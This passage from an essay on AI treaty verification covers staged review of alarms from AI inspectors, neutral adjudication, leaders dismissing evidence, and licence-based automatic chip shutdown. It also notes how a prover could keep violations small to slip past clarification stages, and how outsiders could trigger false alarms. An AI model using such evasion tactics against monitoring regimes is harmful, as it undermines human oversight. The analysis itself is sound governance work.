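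The problem was partly that the evidence was correlated. Almost 100 reports about mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented the story. Agreement among a hundred AI inspectors with the same blind spot could be just as misleading.

Iraq couldn't prove it had disarmed because it had secretly destroyed much of its arsenal in 1991 without keeping adequate records, and the gaps looked like concealment. An honest AI developer could have a similar problem if it lost the records behind its hashes, so it would be wise to keep several copies.

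### Asking questions before imposing penalties

Baker and colleagues propose responding to ambiguous evidence in steps. The verifier would first ask for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the verifier could investigate the suspicious site more intensively, for example by checking a larger sample of its records. It could then ask for tests that reveal more than a yes or no, and for people to look at the evidence. The prover's own employees, who may already have access, would do this at first, and the verifier's employees would do it only in the most serious cases. In an emergency, the verifier could demand a pause while the investigation continued.

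Checking alarms in stages makes false alarms much more manageable. Suppose the inspector's 1,000 false alarms go to a clarification stage that clears 98 percent of them but keeps 95 percent of real violations. About 20 innocent workloads remain. A focused investigation that clears 95 percent of those, and also keeps 95 percent of violations, leaves about one. An alarm that survives both stages has about a 46 percent chance of being a real violation, and people need to see only a few sensitive records. These figures assume that each stage uses new evidence. If a similar model merely reads the same file, the correlation problem returns.

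The main weakness is delay. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could pass the limit of 10^24 operations in about three days, so a treaty that gave the accused five days to answer a question would be too slow. A prover could also keep each violation small enough that it never went beyond the clarification stage. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties, or penalties imposed with some probability, so that a prover could not expect to escape punishment for a long series of ambiguous incidents. This would strengthen deterrence but also punish some innocent provers, which is tolerable only if the penalties are mild.

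### Who settles the dispute?

If two rivals can't agree on what happened, they may need a third party. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre in a neutral country, where both sides control the entrances and nothing enters or leaves without their joint approval. Each side might also keep the right to wipe the data centre's memory if the other attacked the building. Human assessors could examine the disputed records there and announce only whether the prover had complied. They could signal the result with a flag visible from far outside, because a flag would be hard to use for smuggling out a model.

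Human inspection is most useful for physical questions, such as whether a building contains undeclared chips. UN inspectors, for example, were right about Iraq's weapons. For disputes about what a piece of code is for, it makes sense to reserve human review for a few serious appeals.

A neutral adjudicator would give the accused a better chance to contest a finding than arms agreements usually do. But neutrality is hard to maintain when the stakes are this high, since both rivals could pressure the host country. If decisions are made by a council that must be unanimous, an accused member can block any finding against itself, but taking away its vote may let its rivals convict it without good evidence.

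Plan A has no such procedure and ultimately relies on the threat to destroy data centres. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that nuclear deterrence benefits from a fairly clear signal, because radar can detect a missile launch. A warning about AI would be more like an announcement that somebody might have launched, made by a panel of experts who often disagree. Transparency without an agreed way to settle disputes would give both governments more to fight about.

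### When leaders ignore good evidence

Even a correct, well-documented alarm may achieve nothing. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned. Russia denied it, and five years of talks failed to settle the dispute before the treaty ended in 2019. Leaders may also want to believe an excuse, because accepting the evidence would mean admitting their own mistake, offending an ally or slowing a profitable company.

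A president can interpret ambiguous evidence in whatever way is convenient, and some critics consider this the biggest gap in Plan A. Incentives can make cheating unprofitable, but they can't prevent such interpretations. The plan's own account of how it might fail includes regulators who defer to companies and officials who underestimate risks because they are biased towards their own success. Improving the monitor would not fix these problems. The parties can make excuses harder by deciding in advance what counts as a breach and by letting both governments see a finding at the same time.

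Automation could also take the decision about how to respond away from leaders. Harack and colleagues describe chips that need a licence to keep running and hardware that disables itself if moved. An automatic system could withdraw the licence as soon as an inspector reported a violation, leaving no time for excuses or for the banned run to finish.

### What automatic shutdown adds to the trusted base

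If the response to alarms is automatic, a false alarm causes an outage instead of giving a person a file to review. Two independent inspectors of the kind in the table would cause about one wrongful shutdown a day, and two with correlated errors would cause about 500. Both countries would have to trust the inspector's alarms without review, and an outsider who could provoke an alarm could shut down part of another country's economy.

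They would also have to trust the switch, the software that operates it and whoever holds its keys. Baker and colleagues advise caution with monitoring equipment that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any action. But if both countries must agree to a shutdown, the accused can block it. If the chips need regular permission from both countries to keep running, either can shut the other down by withholding it, even over a trade dispute. A third party with a deciding vote would avoid both problems, but would be an obvious target for bribes and threats.

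Automatic action is easiest to justify when the test is exact and the effect is small and reversible. If the hash of a model's weights isn't on the approved list, the system could stop the job using them and keep the weights encrypted for three days while people investigate. A mistake would delay one project by three days. Humans should decide whether to close a whole data centre or act on an AI inspector's opinion about what some research is for, even though they may get it wrong.
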